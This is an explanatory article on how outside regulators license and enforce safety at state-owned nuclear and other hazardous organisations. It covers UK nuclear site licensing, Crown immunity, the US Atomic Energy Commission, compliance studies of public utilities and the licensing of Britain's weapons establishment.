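# External Safety Regulation of State-Owned and State-Affiliated Organisations in Dangerous Technologies

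## What is external safety regulation of a state body?

External safety regulation of a state body is the supervision of a government-owned organisation by a safety authority outside the organisation's chain of command that has legal power to set and enforce conditions on its work. Governments own, fund or hire many of the organisations that handle nuclear material and dangerous pathogens, and they increasingly back developers of advanced AI. State bodies have often answered only to the ministry that wanted the work done, whereas a private firm that runs a reactor answers to an outside inspectorate.

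A government may want a dangerous technology to succeed for the sake of electricity, weapons or prestige, while also having to judge whether a given plant is safe enough to run. Suppose an inspector finds a doubtful weld a month before a reactor is due to start. If the inspector and the project manager report to the same minister, and the minister has promised the reactor to Parliament, the minister has to weigh the doubt against the promise and may favour the promise without anyone being dishonest. An outside regulator avoids this conflict because it isn't responsible for meeting the start date.

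### How a licence works

An outside regulator usually controls an operator through a licence, which gives legal permission to operate under binding conditions. The regulator can vary or withdraw the licence. In Britain, state-owned and private operators hold the same kind of nuclear site licence. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, a site needs one before anyone installs or operates a reactor there, although Parliament at first exempted the state's own Atomic Energy Authority. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a statutory corporation, has run the system since 2014. The map of licensed sites in ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) includes those of Sellafield Ltd and the warhead maker AWE, both state-owned, as well as those of EDF Energy and Rolls-Royce Submarines.

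An applicant must be a body corporate, such as an ordinary company, a statutory corporation or a chartered body. It must also control the land for as long as the hazard will last, which ONR warns may mean a lease of several hundred years for a power reactor. The applicant then sends the Chief Nuclear Inspector a dossier that describes the plant, justifies the site, sets out the staffing and management, and explains how the operator will dismantle the plant.

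The dossier also contains the safety case, which is the operator's documented argument, with evidence, that the activity is acceptably safe. Legally, "acceptably" means that the operator has reduced risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". ONR (2020) explains in its enforcement policy that the operator must adopt and pay for an available safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would avert. The operator is responsible for making the argument, and the regulator looks for flaws in it.

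ONR's assessors examine the dossier and may ask for "shadow working", in which the applicant runs its organisation as if it already had the licence. They also consult the environmental regulator. The Chief Nuclear Inspector then decides whether to grant the licence, which needs no minister's signature. A refused applicant has no statutory right of appeal but can seek a review of the process or challenge the decision in court. Ministers still have some control. For example, the energy ministry checks the applicant's finances, and an operator that wants to enrich uranium or extract plutonium needs a separate government permit, as ONR notes.

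Each licence normally carries 36 standard conditions on subjects such as training, maintenance, emergency plans, radioactive waste and a nuclear safety committee. The last condition requires the operator to keep enough money and competent people to run the site safely. Most conditions set goals, and the operator writes its own arrangements for meeting them. ONR can then bar the operator from changing an arrangement without approval.

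The operator of a licensed site still needs ONR's permission before switching anything on. ONR may grant the licence before the safety report for construction exists, because this brings the site under its powers sooner. It then sets hold points, typically at the first structural concrete, the arrival of nuclear fuel and the first self-sustaining chain reaction. At each one, the operator must stop, submit a further safety case and wait for permission. ONR therefore bases the licence decision mostly on the organisation and the site, and assesses the plant itself in stages afterwards.

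Once work is under way, inspectors check it by sampling. If they find something wrong, they can use advice, warning letters, formal notices, orders under the licence or prosecution, and ONR states that these powers do not form a hierarchy. An improvement notice sets out the breach, the remedy and the deadline, while a prohibition notice forbids an activity. The recipient can appeal against either notice to an employment tribunal.

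In December 2025, inspectors visited an electrical building at the Hinkley Point C construction site in Somerset. They found no adequate fire risk assessment, too few emergency exits for the number of workers and combustible material piled in a staircase, and ONR served a fire enforcement notice on five organisations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Hinkley faces fire safety action*. A notice can be enough to resolve a matter. EDF received one after an incident at Hartlepool power station in May 2025 and met its terms, according to ONR's *EDF complies with improvement notice*.

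Other cases go to court. In England and Wales, ONR prosecutes in its own name when it has a realistic prospect of conviction and a prosecution would serve the public interest. In Scotland, the public prosecutor decides whether to prosecute. The higher courts can impose unlimited fines, and ONR can also pursue individual directors and managers whose consent or neglect led to the offence.

ONR can use its licence powers to direct an operation to cease. It can also revoke the licence, but any spent fuel on the site would remain dangerous, and ONR's residual powers over an unlicensed site are weaker and less flexible. ONR therefore discourages removing a licence while a radiation danger remains. For a regulator facing a dangerous operator, the sensible course is to halt the operation and keep the operator bound by its licence.

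### Four ways to oversee a state body

Governments have not always wanted their own establishments under a regime like that. Roughly in order of independence, these are the arrangements open to them:

| Arrangement | Who can stop work | Who faces punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation: the department that runs or funds the activity sets and enforces its safety rules | The department | Its staff and contractors, if the department chooses; never the department |
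| Internal regulator: a separate safety office under the same minister or department head | The safety office, unless the minister or department head overrules it | Staff and contractors, through the department's own discipline and contracts |
| Advisory oversight board: an independent body that may inspect and recommend | The department, if it accepts the advice | Nobody, on the board's authority |
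| External licensing: a regulator outside the chain of command | The regulator | The operator and its directors, in court, unless immunity protects them |

The more independent bodies in this table are not always more powerful. An internal regulator with a supportive minister can halt a reactor immediately, while an advisory board may only be able to write a report, even if its members are the most independent-minded experts in the country. The board's influence depends on whether anyone with authority reads the report and takes its findings seriously.

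Real governments also mix the arrangements. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2002), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, described Britain as having an outside regulator for its defence research facilities, shared with the civil industry, and an internal regulator for warheads and naval reactors. By contrast, according to the same report, the US Department of Energy (DOE) and its predecessors had regulated nuclear and worker safety at their own facilities since 1946, and the DOE was the only federal agency essentially exempt from the two outside regulators that would otherwise have overseen it.

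### Owner, operator and regulator

Who owns a site, who runs it and who regulates it are separate questions, though arguments about state bodies often conflate them. The answer to one can change while the others stay the same.

In contractor operation, the government keeps the site and hires another organisation to run it. The DOE's science laboratories worked this way in 2002. The University of Chicago ran Argonne, for example, and the University of California ran Lawrence Berkeley. Privatisation is the sale of the state body or its assets to private owners. A government that hires a contractor still owns the site, and usually the hazard too, although people sometimes call this arrangement privatisation.

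Neither arrangement determines who regulates. Contractors ran both NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the DOE's Berkeley laboratory in 2002, but GAO pointed out that NASA's contractor worked under outside regulation and the DOE's did not. Britain first brought in private contractors to run its two nuclear defence research facilities, then moved much of the facilities' oversight to outside regulators within two years. The DOE leased its uranium enrichment plants to a private company, and outside regulators took over there while the plants stayed in federal ownership. A regulator can also be replaced without any need for sites to change hands, as when ONR took over the regulation of Britain's licensed sites from its predecessor in 2014.

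British licensing law makes the same distinctions. A licence belongs to one named operator and cannot be transferred, so a new operator must apply for its own. When the licensee's ownership changes by 5% or more, the company at first only has to tell ONR within ten days of learning of the change, and ONR informs the energy ministry. A substantive change of owner can also require a new licence. If a parent body owns the licensee, ONR requires the licensee to be the "controlling mind" on the site, with independent authority over it. The parent may provide money and strategy, but a licensee that has to ask its owner before shutting down an unsafe process would fail that test, whether the owner is public or private.

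### Crown and sovereign immunity

A state body with an outside regulator may still have a legal protection that no private firm has. Under Crown immunity in Britain, a statute does not bind the state, or nobody can prosecute or fine the state under it, unless the law provides otherwise. Sovereign immunity is the broader term and the usual one in the United States, where the federal government can face legal penalties only to the extent that Congress has consented.

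The rule has a stronger and a weaker form. In the stronger form, the state body has no duty to obey the statute. In the weaker form, it has the duty but is exempt from the penalty, which is how ONR's enforcement works in Britain. Crown bodies must comply with nuclear, health and safety, security and transport law, but ONR cannot prosecute them or serve them with a statutory notice. It issues non-statutory notices instead, under an arrangement made by the Cabinet Office. Where ONR would have prosecuted a private firm, it can censure the Crown body, which means issuing a formal reprimand without a fine.

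How much this matters depends on the body's legal form, because government ownership does not by itself make a company part of the Crown. Sellafield Ltd was already state-owned in April 2019, when a court fined it £380,000 for safety breaches involving equipment for processing plutonium. ONR brought the prosecution and listed it as routine enforcement news in its slides for a public forum that year (ONR, 2019). A ministry running the same equipment with its own civil servants would have received a censure instead. The rule that only a body corporate can hold a site licence therefore also gives the regulator an organisation it can prosecute.

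### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States made the best-known attempt to do without this separation. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a virtual government monopoly of nuclear technology and put a five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge of it. In 1954, largely out of fear that the Soviet Union or Britain would win the race for civilian nuclear power, Congress opened the technology to private companies. The new Act made the AEC responsible for continuing to make weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010) judge that these functions proved "incompatible" within a single agency. Both were historians at the agency that inherited the AEC's regulatory work, so they had little reason to defend the old arrangement, but the episodes they describe support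 their judgment.

The US Atomic Energy Commission had to regulate the same firms it was trying to attract into nuclear power. From 1955 it offered them free research in its laboratories, subsidies for their own research and a seven-year waiver of charges for using government-owned fuel. Meanwhile, its regulatory staff had to write safety rules for reactors that few people had experience of running. Willard Libby, one of the commissioners, feared in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". He had a respectable case, because promoters knew that one bad accident could wreck the industry and so had their own reasons to care about safety, and because the lack of operating experience made it hard to tell an essential rule from an excessive one. But promoters' incentive to prevent an accident is weakest when the accident seems unlikely and the precautions are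 certain to cause delay.

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a design that produces more fuel than it burns, on the Michigan shore of Lake Erie. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, had reservations. The committee could only advise, and the AEC granted the construction permit anyway. The agency's overseers in Congress were furious. Walker and Wellock treat the affair as early evidence that the wish to promote nuclear power could influence the AEC's judgement on safety.

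Through the 1960s, critics attacked the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment. By 1974, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), even supporters of nuclear power agreed that promotion and regulation belonged in different agencies. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and the AEC's two successors began operating on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The NRC took over licensing, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and development until it became part of the new DOE in October 1977.

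The split gave private nuclear plants a regulator that did not also promote reactors, but it did much less for the government's own facilities. The agency that ran the laboratories and weapons plants kept the power to decide whether they were safe, except for a limited set of activities that Congress has specifically placed under the NRC. GAO found this arrangement still in place in 2002, after one Energy Secretary had promised to end self-regulation and another had decided to keep it.

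## Why are state bodies harder to regulate than private firms?

An outside regulator with full legal powers may still find it harder to change the behaviour of a government agency than that of a private company. In their 1977 essay *Can the government regulate itself?*, James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, and Patricia Rachal doubted that one agency could change another's behaviour well, however efficient and responsive the agencies were.

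Wilson and Rachal's first reason was money, according to Koppell (1998) in *Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions*. The US government can put pressure on a private hospital through Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for elderly and poor people, because the hospital wants the payments. A veterans' hospital gets its own appropriation from Congress, so the health department can't put pressure on it in this way. Wilson and Rachal also thought that public bodies can defend themselves by citing competing goals. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, had a worse pollution record than most private utilities, but its mission was to supply cheap electricity to poor people, and reducing pollution would have raised the price. The Boston Housing Authority similarly defended its breaches of the housing code by citing its duty to keep rents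 low.

A regulator also has no say over another agency's budget, staff or structure, and the regulated agency can look for allies elsewhere in government. The TVA, for example, resisted federal environmental review and endangered species laws over its Tellico Dam, lost a series of administrative and court battles, and then won an exemption from Congress. Wilson and Rachal concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible". They suggested that people who wanted more regulation might do better to leave day-to-day operations in private hands.

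All of Wilson and Rachal's examples were public bodies, and Koppell objected that without private ones for comparison, their evidence could equally mean that government cannot regulate anyone. He added that cutting off a hospital's funds is too blunt a threat to use often, and that regulators of private industry also have to balance competing goals, as when the US aviation regulator had to promote airlines and keep them safe. Private companies can be good at political pressure too. Koppell then compared 16 published case studies, half of them about public bodies. The courts played an active part in half of the public cases and a quarter of the private ones, the reverse of what Wilson and Rachal had led him to expect. As he stressed, 16 cases can't settle much, and some of those court battles may have come from citizens suing an agency rather than from one agency suing another. But his objection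 to the essay was fair, and a proper test needs many public and private bodies that do the same job under the same rule.

### When it pays to break the rule

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, carried out a test of this kind, and they began by turning the older argument into a model. An organisation complies with a rule when compliance costs it less than it can expect to lose by violating the rule. They put this in words, but it is easy to write in symbols. The organisation complies if

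*c* + *k* < *p*(1 − *a*)*F* + *r*

Here *c* is the direct cost of compliance, such as new equipment, and *k* is the difficulty of raising the money. On the other side, *p* is the chance of a penalty, *a* is the chance that an appeal overturns it, *F* is the size of the penalty, and *r* is the indirect loss from a violation, such as lost customers or a lower share price.

Konisky and Teodoro assume that *c* and *F* are the same for everyone, but that the other terms differ between private firms and public agencies. A firm can often pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, especially if its competitors must comply too. A public manager has to persuade politicians to raise a charge or a budget, so *k* is higher for an agency. Regulators are also less likely to penalise an agency, and an agency is more likely to win if it appeals through the courts or the legislature. Market pressure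 on an agency is weaker too, because it seldom has competitors and almost never faces closure.

Suppose that a rule requires a water utility to install a new filter. The figures below are invented.

| | Private firm | Public agency |
|---|---|---|
| Filter (*c*) | $1.0m | $1.0m |
| Trouble of finding the money (*k*) | $0.1m | $0.4m |
| **Cost of complying** | **$1.1m** | **$1.4m** |
| Chance of a fine (*p*) | 50% | 30% |
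| Chance that an appeal overturns it (*a*) | 10% | 40% |
| Fine (*F*) | $2.0m | $2.0m |
| Expected fine | $0.90m | $0.36m |
| Indirect loss (*r*) | $0.50m | $0.10m |
| **Expected cost of violating** | **$1.40m** | **$0.46m** |
| Decision | Complies | Violates |

The firm buys the filter and the agency doesn't, though both face the same rule, equipment bill and fine. Even if the agency faced the firm's chances of a fine and of a successful appeal, it would expect to lose $1.0 million by violating, less than the $1.4 million that compliance would cost it. A regulator that relied on the size of the fine alone would have to raise it above $7.2 million. The original $2 million would be enough if the fine were certain and no appeal could overturn it. A grant that paid for the filter would also work, because the remaining trouble of complying would cost the agency at most $0.4 million, less than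 the $0.46 million it expects to lose by violating.

In the model, the regulator also weighs consequences, and punishes a violation when ignoring it would be worse for the regulator than punishing it. An unfiltered water supply does the same harm whoever owns it, so ignoring the violation is equally bad for the regulator in either case. Punishing an agency is worse for the regulator than punishing a private firm, because the regulator may depend on the agency's services, its staff may see the agency's managers as fellow public servants, and politicians may later overturn the penalty, which would waste the regulator's effort.

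Some of these assumptions are less well supported than others. Konisky and Teodoro took the idea that agencies win their appeals more often largely from case studies, nearly all of them about one US federal agency regulating another. Also, a private water company is usually a local monopoly whose prices a state commission sets, so its customers, like a city's, can't leave after a violation. Such a firm's indirect loss may be small.

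### Evidence from air and water

The model predicts that public bodies will break rules more often than similar private ones, and that regulators will punish them less. Konisky and Teodoro tested both predictions using federal records from the US Clean Air Act and Safe Drinking Water Act. They chose public and private facilities that do much the same work.

The air pollution data cover 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. In a given year, just over 11% of these facilities were out of compliance in some way, and just over 5% were high-priority violators, meaning that they failed, often persistently, to meet the law's core obligations. The drinking water data, from 2010 to 2013, cover the 4,277 utilities that served at least 10,000 people. Governments owned 89% of these. The records separate health violations,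 in which the water contains too much of a contaminant or the utility skips a required treatment, from monitoring violations, in which the utility fails to test the water or report the results properly.

A raw comparison of public and private facilities could mislead, because public hospitals may be in poorer places and public waterworks may be older. Konisky and Teodoro therefore controlled for each facility's type, size, earlier violations and earlier dealings with regulators. For utilities, they also controlled for the system's age, the water's source and whether the utility bought it from a wholesaler. Their other controls were the county's racial make-up, poverty, income and unemployment, and the state and year.

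| Outcome | Public compared with similar private | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any non-compliance (air) | About 9% more | Yes |
| High-priority violator (air) | About 20% more | Yes |
| Health violations (water) | 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring violations (water) | 29% more | Yes |
| Violator receives any sanction (air) | About 1% less likely | No |
| Violator receives a fine (air) | About 20% less likely | Yes |
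| Violator receives formal enforcement (water) | 3% less likely | No |

The first four figures are relative to the averages, which are low. For the air rules, public ownership raised the chance of a violation in a given year by about one percentage point. For water, it added 0.02 health violations and 0.18 monitoring violations per utility per year. These differences are modest, but they add up over thousands of facilities.

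The evidence on punishment is weaker than the evidence on compliance. Only one of the three results, on fines for air pollution, is statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro reply that their data cover almost every facility of each kind, so the gaps they measured are real and not accidents of sampling. That is reasonable as a description of those years, but a gap of 1% or 3% could still have arisen by chance and is weak evidence of what regulators will do next. Their summary for policymakers (Teodoro and Konisky 2015, in *Environmental Regulation*) lists all three enforcement gaps without mentioning that two are not statistically significant.

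The compliance result also has limits. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air analysis to all large sources of pollution, public facilities still did worse on average, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to the variety of facilities in the wider group, which might include both a town incinerator and a corporate aluminium smelter. Local governments also owned 87% of the public power plants and 95% of the public water utilities, while the federal government owned only 15 of the power plants, 49 of the hospitals and 73 of the utilities. The compliance gap also appeared among these federal facilities, but the enforcement results were mixed when Konisky and Teodoro analysed the levels of government separately.

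Under-reporting could bias this comparison, but it probably makes the gap between public and private utilities look smaller than it is. A violation is recorded only if somebody notices and reports it, and a federal audit in 2011 found that states under-report violations of the water rules. If state officials go easier on public utilities, the records miss more of those utilities' violations.

Wallsten and Kosec (2008), in *The effects of ownership and benchmark competition*, read the water records differently. They studied every community water system in the United States from 1997 to 2003 and concluded that ownership does not generally affect compliance. Systems had fewer violations where there was "benchmark competition", meaning that customers or regulators could compare a system with others nearby. An earlier version, Kosec and Wallsten (2005), *Public or Private Drinking Water?*, found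 that public systems were somewhat more likely to exceed the limits on contaminants and private ones somewhat more likely to break the monitoring rules, but that both patterns reversed among systems serving more than 100,000 people. Konisky and Teodoro reply that the 2008 article contains several differences between public and private systems and, allowing for differences in method, broadly agrees with their own results. The two pairs seem to disagree partly about whether small differences matter.

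Later work has only partly replicated Konisky and Teodoro's findings. In *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership*, Fu, Liu and Swallow (2020) used records on more than 300,000 water systems from 1988 to 2017 and compared systems within the same municipality. They too found more contamination and treatment violations under public ownership, but they found fewer monitoring violations, the opposite of Konisky and Teodoro's result. They suspect that some private owners skip tests to avoid discovering an expensive problem, so they decline to conclude that public water is less safe. Size may explain part of the conflict, because their data include tiny systems at petrol stations and restaurants, whereas Konisky and Teodoro left out every utility with fewer than 10,000 customers. But Fu, Liu and Swallow found the same pattern in community systems alone, so including petrol stations and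 restaurants can't fully explain the difference.

*Can Private Water Companies Deliver Quality?*, an undated paper on 52,011 municipal systems, reports that private systems did worse than public ones, even though its data cover the same years as Konisky and Teodoro's, 2010 to 2013.

All of these studies compare bodies that differ in many ways besides their owner. Sorensen Montoya (2024), in *Privatization and Quality*, addressed this problem by following municipal systems that private companies bought in four states and comparing them with similar systems that stayed public. The sales led to about 1.4 fewer violations, against an average of 1.17 in her sample, and to a 20% fall in an index of contaminants. The study has the best design of the group, although it is still a working paper. But every system sold also came under a price regulator, and this type of price regulation rewards companies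 for investing in equipment, so some of the improvement may be due to the extra regulator.

On balance, the American records suggest that public bodies do slightly worse than private firms on water and air quality, but they do not settle the question of monitoring. They are weaker evidence about catastrophes, because pollution rules produce thousands of minor breaches that researchers can count, while a reactor or pathogen laboratory may run for decades before it has a serious accident. Under the model, the gap could be wider for a national weapons plant than for a town waterworks, because the plant has no substitute and has powerful allies. But the plant's managers also know that one disaster could end the programme, and data on water and air pollution cannot show which effect is stronger.

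### Taking the state to court

Public bodies are less likely to be penalised than private firms, partly because of legal immunity. In British workplace safety law, Crown immunity comes from Section 48 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Section 48 binds the Crown to the Act's general duties but exempts it from sections 21 to 25, which contain the power to serve improvement and prohibition notices, and sections 33 to 42, which contain the offences.

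Crown bodies are immune from prosecution, so the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates most British workplaces, uses a procedure called Crown censure instead. An inspector builds the case as if for court, and it goes through the same internal approval. HSE's *Enforcement against Crown bodies* requires the approving officer to be satisfied that, without the immunity, there would have been enough evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction. HSE then notifies the body at a senior level that it intends to begin the procedure, and it may summon the body to receive the censure. It publishes the body's name and the date, place and alleged breach.

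A body that accepts a censure admits the breach. The Ministry of Defence did so after George Partridge died during a diving exercise, according to SHP Online, a trade publication. HSE has itself accepted a censure over an injury to one of its own workers, HSM reported. Censures are rare. Mondaq's legal commentary *What happens when the crown breaches its health and safety duties* counted 38 between May 1999 and about the end of 2019. It suggests one reason is that many public bodies have no immunity. Local councils, for instance, are not part of the Crown, and a court fined Hampshire County Council £1.4 million in December 2019 for breaches that led to life-changing injuries.

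Parliament could remove the immunity by amending Section 48. A minister told Parliament that HSE was considering what removal would involve, but that the government had no immediate plans to change the law (Hansard, 1994). The immunity was still in place three decades later.

In the United States, one federal agency has difficulty regulating another when both are part of the executive branch. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Energy (DOE), for example, both answer to the president, and the Justice Department has long maintained that one such agency cannot sue another because the president would be on both sides of the case. President Carter's 1979 executive order directs agencies whose heads the president can dismiss at will to take their legal disputes to the Attorney General before going to court. Wilson and Rachal wrote in 1977 that most constitutional scholars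 thought a court would breach the separation of powers if it settled a dispute between agencies.

A state government is outside the president's chain of command, so it can sue a federal agency. In 1986 Ohio sued the DOE over its uranium plant at Fernald, near Cincinnati, and asked for fines under the federal laws on water pollution and hazardous waste. In April 1992 the Supreme Court held in *Department of Energy v. Ohio* that Congress had not clearly given up the federal government's immunity from fines for past violations. A judge could still order the DOE to obey the law and fine it for defying the order, but until someone obtained such an order, the DOE could pollute without being fined.

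Congress responded within six months with the Federal Facility Compliance Act of October 1992, which made federal agencies liable to fines under the hazardous waste law, including fines for past violations. It also let the EPA issue administrative orders against other federal agencies after giving them a chance to confer with the head of the EPA. But Congress did not change the ruling on water pollution, and the hazardous waste law excludes the radioactive materials covered by the Atomic Energy Act. The 1992 Act let states fine the DOE for leaking drums of solvent, for example, but gave no one outside the department any power over the safety of its reactors.

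### Does it help to fine the state?

Even if Congress or Parliament removed every immunity, a fine might achieve nothing, because the state would be paying itself. If a British court could fine the Ministry of Defence, the money would leave one public account and return to the Treasury. Konisky and Teodoro add that a fine on an agency punishes the public that the regulator is there to protect. Threatening closure is no more effective, since, as they note, the EPA could hardly put the US Navy out of business.

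In the model, a fine on a state body influences safety decisions through its cost to the people who run the organisation, even though the state as a whole is no poorer. If the fine comes out of a department's fixed budget, its managers lose money they wanted to spend on something else, but they lose nothing if the finance ministry quietly makes up the difference. A fine therefore works only when the budget rules make managers bear the loss, and it may then take money away from the repairs the regulator wanted.

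A fine on a state body can be more than a transfer within the same government. Fines under the 1992 Act can pass from the federal government to a state, which must generally spend them on environmental work. A public corporation with its own income, such as the TVA, must pay fines from customer revenue or reserves, much as a private utility would.

Publicity penalises the organisation directly, at no cost to the treasury. A censure puts an official admission on the public record, and a minister may have to answer for it in Parliament. The effect of a censure depends on whether anyone outside the safety profession notices it. It must be weaker for a secret weapons site, because the regulator can publish few details.

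Section 48 leaves individual Crown servants open to prosecution even though their department is immune, and a fine they pay personally doesn't just move public money around. But HSE's *Proceeding against Crown employees (HSWA s7 36(2))* states that HSE had "no intention whatsoever" of prosecuting an individual civil servant as a substitute for the department. This is fair to junior staff, who would otherwise take the blame for decisions made above them. It also leaves a gap, because many serious failures come from a long series of small decisions, and there may then be no individual whom it would be just to prosecute and no organisation that can legally be prosecuted.

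An order to stop work is the most promising of these responses. A budget transfer can't make up for lost time, and the delay matters most when managers are under pressure to meet a deadline. But stopping is more realistic for some hazards than for others. A research reactor can usually stand idle, but a city can't go without water while its utility fixes a pump.

British law is weakest when a regulator tells a government department to stop, because the notice is non-statutory and a department that ignores it risks only a censure. A state-owned company outside the Crown, such as Sellafield Ltd, does not have this protection.

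## How did Britain put its atomic establishments under licence?

An accident at a state plant led Britain to begin licensing nuclear sites in 1959. Even so, Britain left the state's own atomic research laboratories outside the system until 1990 and its warhead factories until 1997.

In October 1957 a reactor caught fire at Windscale, on the Cumbrian coast. It was one of two that made plutonium for bombs, and it belonged to the UK Atomic Energy Authority, a public corporation that had taken over the government's atomic work in 1954. Radioactive iodine drifted over nearby farmland, and officials stopped the sale of milk from the area. After the fire, it was hard to argue that operators alone should judge the safety of their reactors. Parliament passed a licensing Act in 1959, which led to the creation of the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's predecessor.

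The Act required every operator "other than the Authority" to hold a licence, and Parliament kept this exemption when it replaced the Act in 1965. State ownership alone can't explain the exemption, because the electricity boards building Britain's nuclear power stations were also state-owned and did need licences. A more likely reason is that most of the country's reactor experts worked for the Authority in 1959, and a new inspectorate would have struggled to find anyone better qualified to check their work. That was a fair argument for the first few years, but the exemption lasted three decades.

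Ministers ended the Authority's exemption from licensing on 31 October 1990, when *The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 (Repeal and Modifications) Regulations 1990* removed the words "other than the Authority" from section 1 of the 1965 Act. They did not need a new Act of Parliament because the Health and Safety at Work Act let ministers amend older safety laws by regulation. The inspectorate licensed all of the Authority's sites that year, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

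The Regulations give no reason for the timing. One possible reason is that the Authority had come to look more like a business. Since 1986 it had operated as a trading fund, so it had to cover its costs from what it earned, and an organisation that sells its services has a weak claim to a privilege that other nuclear firms lack. Privatisation came later, when the Authority had been a licensed public body for more than five years. Its commercial arm, AEA Technology, became a separate company in March 1996 and joined the stock exchange that September, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Engineering companies* records. The Authority kept its land at Harwell, in Oxfordshire, along with the old waste and the site licence.

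The old exemption had never freed the Authority from its duty to compensate people for radiation damage, and the 1990 Regulations preserved that duty for every site it had ever occupied. The Regulations also kept a smaller exemption, under which the Authority still did not need the separate government permit for extracting plutonium or enriching uranium.

### A company to hold the licence

The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which develops and maintains Britain's nuclear warheads at Aldermaston and Burghfield in Berkshire, was legally harder to license. It had moved from the Authority to the Ministry of Defence in 1973, so by 1990 it belonged to the Crown and its staff were civil servants. The repeal of the Authority's exemption therefore did not affect it.

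The ministry would have been an awkward licensee. Parliament would have had to make the licensing law bind the Crown, and inspectors would then have been regulating an operator they couldn't prosecute. The site's "controlling mind" would also have been hard to identify, because the Defence Secretary was both the customer for the warheads and the employer of everyone who made them.

Changing the operator removed most of these difficulties. The *Atomic Weapons Establishment Act 1991* allows the Defence Secretary to designate weapons work and premises by order, and then to hire a company to do the work there. That company, or another, can take over the civil servants as employees and acquire rights over the land and equipment. The operator is then a company with its own directors and staff, which can apply for a licence and be held responsible for breaching it.

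The government chose a private contractor, but a state-owned company could also have been licensed. The Act expressly covers a company that the Defence Secretary has formed, and provides public money for one that the Defence Secretary wholly owns.

The 1991 Act did not itself bring in outside regulation, and a schedule to it gave the contractor several of the ministry's legal privileges. For some purposes of pollution and planning law, the contractor's premises count as the Crown's, and the Defence Secretary can exempt them from health and safety law as if the Crown still ran them. As a safeguard, ministers can amend the schedule by order only to keep or reduce these privileges.

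They used this power in *The Atomic Weapons Establishment Act 1991 Amendment Order 1997*, which rewrote the paragraph on nuclear licensing. On 30 June 1997 Lord Gilbert, a defence minister, announced that the Chief Inspector of Nuclear Installations had granted AWE's management contractor, Hunting-BRAE Ltd, a licence effective the next day. The two sites would come under the same regime as civil sites, with regular inspections, to give "independent assurance" that the work was safe, according to Hansard.

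The Order altered the normal licence in a way that suits a temporary operator. A civil licensee generally remains responsible for its site until the regulator is satisfied that the danger has gone or someone else takes on a new licence, but AWE's contractor is responsible only while it occupies the site. This makes the job easier to hand over but leaves the state responsible for the long-term hazard, so the 1991 Act lets the Defence Secretary take on a contractor's liabilities.

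### What the ministry kept

Under one large exception in the 1997 Order, licence conditions do not apply to the extent that they affect the design of a nuclear device, or of any other device, apart from a reactor, meant to simulate a nuclear device.

If inspectors are worried about the conventional explosive inside a warhead, they can use the licence to control how workers handle the warhead, how many warheads may be in one building and what happens if a fire starts. They can't require the designers to use a less sensitive explosive. The words "to the extent that" keep the exception fairly narrow, because a condition that affects design still applies in every other respect. But engineers usually prefer removing a hazard to guarding against it, and the outside regulator can't require that for warheads.

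The exception probably exists because few people are allowed to know how a warhead works, and because a government is unlikely to let a safety inspector decide what its deterrent should be. These are good reasons to vet the inspectors and keep their reports secret, but weaker reasons to deny a vetted inspector any power over the design.

The Ministry of Defence also kept control of naval reactors. The 1965 Act never applied to a reactor that forms part of a means of transport, so a submarine's reactor needs no site licence whoever owns or operates the submarine. The ministry's internal regulator for warheads and naval propulsion is now the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator (DNSR), which is separate from the teams that run the weapons and submarine programmes.

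After 1997, responsibility for safety was divided roughly as follows:

| Activity | Main safety regulator | Legal reason |
|---|---|---|
| Handling nuclear material at Aldermaston and Burghfield | Outside inspectorate | A company holds the licence |
| Designing a warhead | Ministry of Defence | The 1997 exception |
| Running a submarine's reactor | Ministry of Defence | The 1965 Act leaves out reactors in transport |
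| Building or refitting submarines at a company's yard | Outside inspectorate for the site, the ministry for the submarine's reactor | The company holds a licence for the yard |
| Running a naval base | Ministry of Defence | The Crown operates it |

The boundary therefore runs through some sites. ONR lists the submarine yards at Barrow, Devonport and Rosyth among its licensed sites, along with Rolls-Royce's reactor and fuel plants in Derby. When a submarine is in one of these yards, ONR regulates the dock and DNSR regulates the submarine's reactor, although an accident in either could endanger the other. The two regulators have to cooperate closely, and the operator has to satisfy both.

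### What the change cost and achieved

British officials gave the most favourable account of AWE's transition when GAO interviewed them for its 2002 report on American laboratories. They said the move from internal to external regulation took just two years and required only minor upgrades to the facilities. They also believed it had increased safety, improved public credibility and made it easier for workers to raise safety concerns.

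GAO reviewed whether the costs and benefits its interviewees reported were reasonable, but did not verify them. The British officials also had some interest in describing their own government's policy as a success. The claim about workers is particularly hard to assess, because GAO said it interviewed agencies, contractors and regulators in Europe but did not mention workers or their unions, and managers may sincerely think that staff feel free to speak when they don't.

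The officials who gave the figure of two years must have been counting only the last stage, after a contractor had taken over, because six years passed between the 1991 Act and the licence. A government that starts with a ministry staffed by civil servants would have to allow time for the earlier stages too.

"Only minor upgrades" could mean that the plants were already in good condition, so the licence cost little because there was little to fix. It could also mean that the inspectorate accepted old buildings because rebuilding them was not "reasonably practicable", in which case the expensive work may only have been put off. The officials' statements don't show which explanation is correct.

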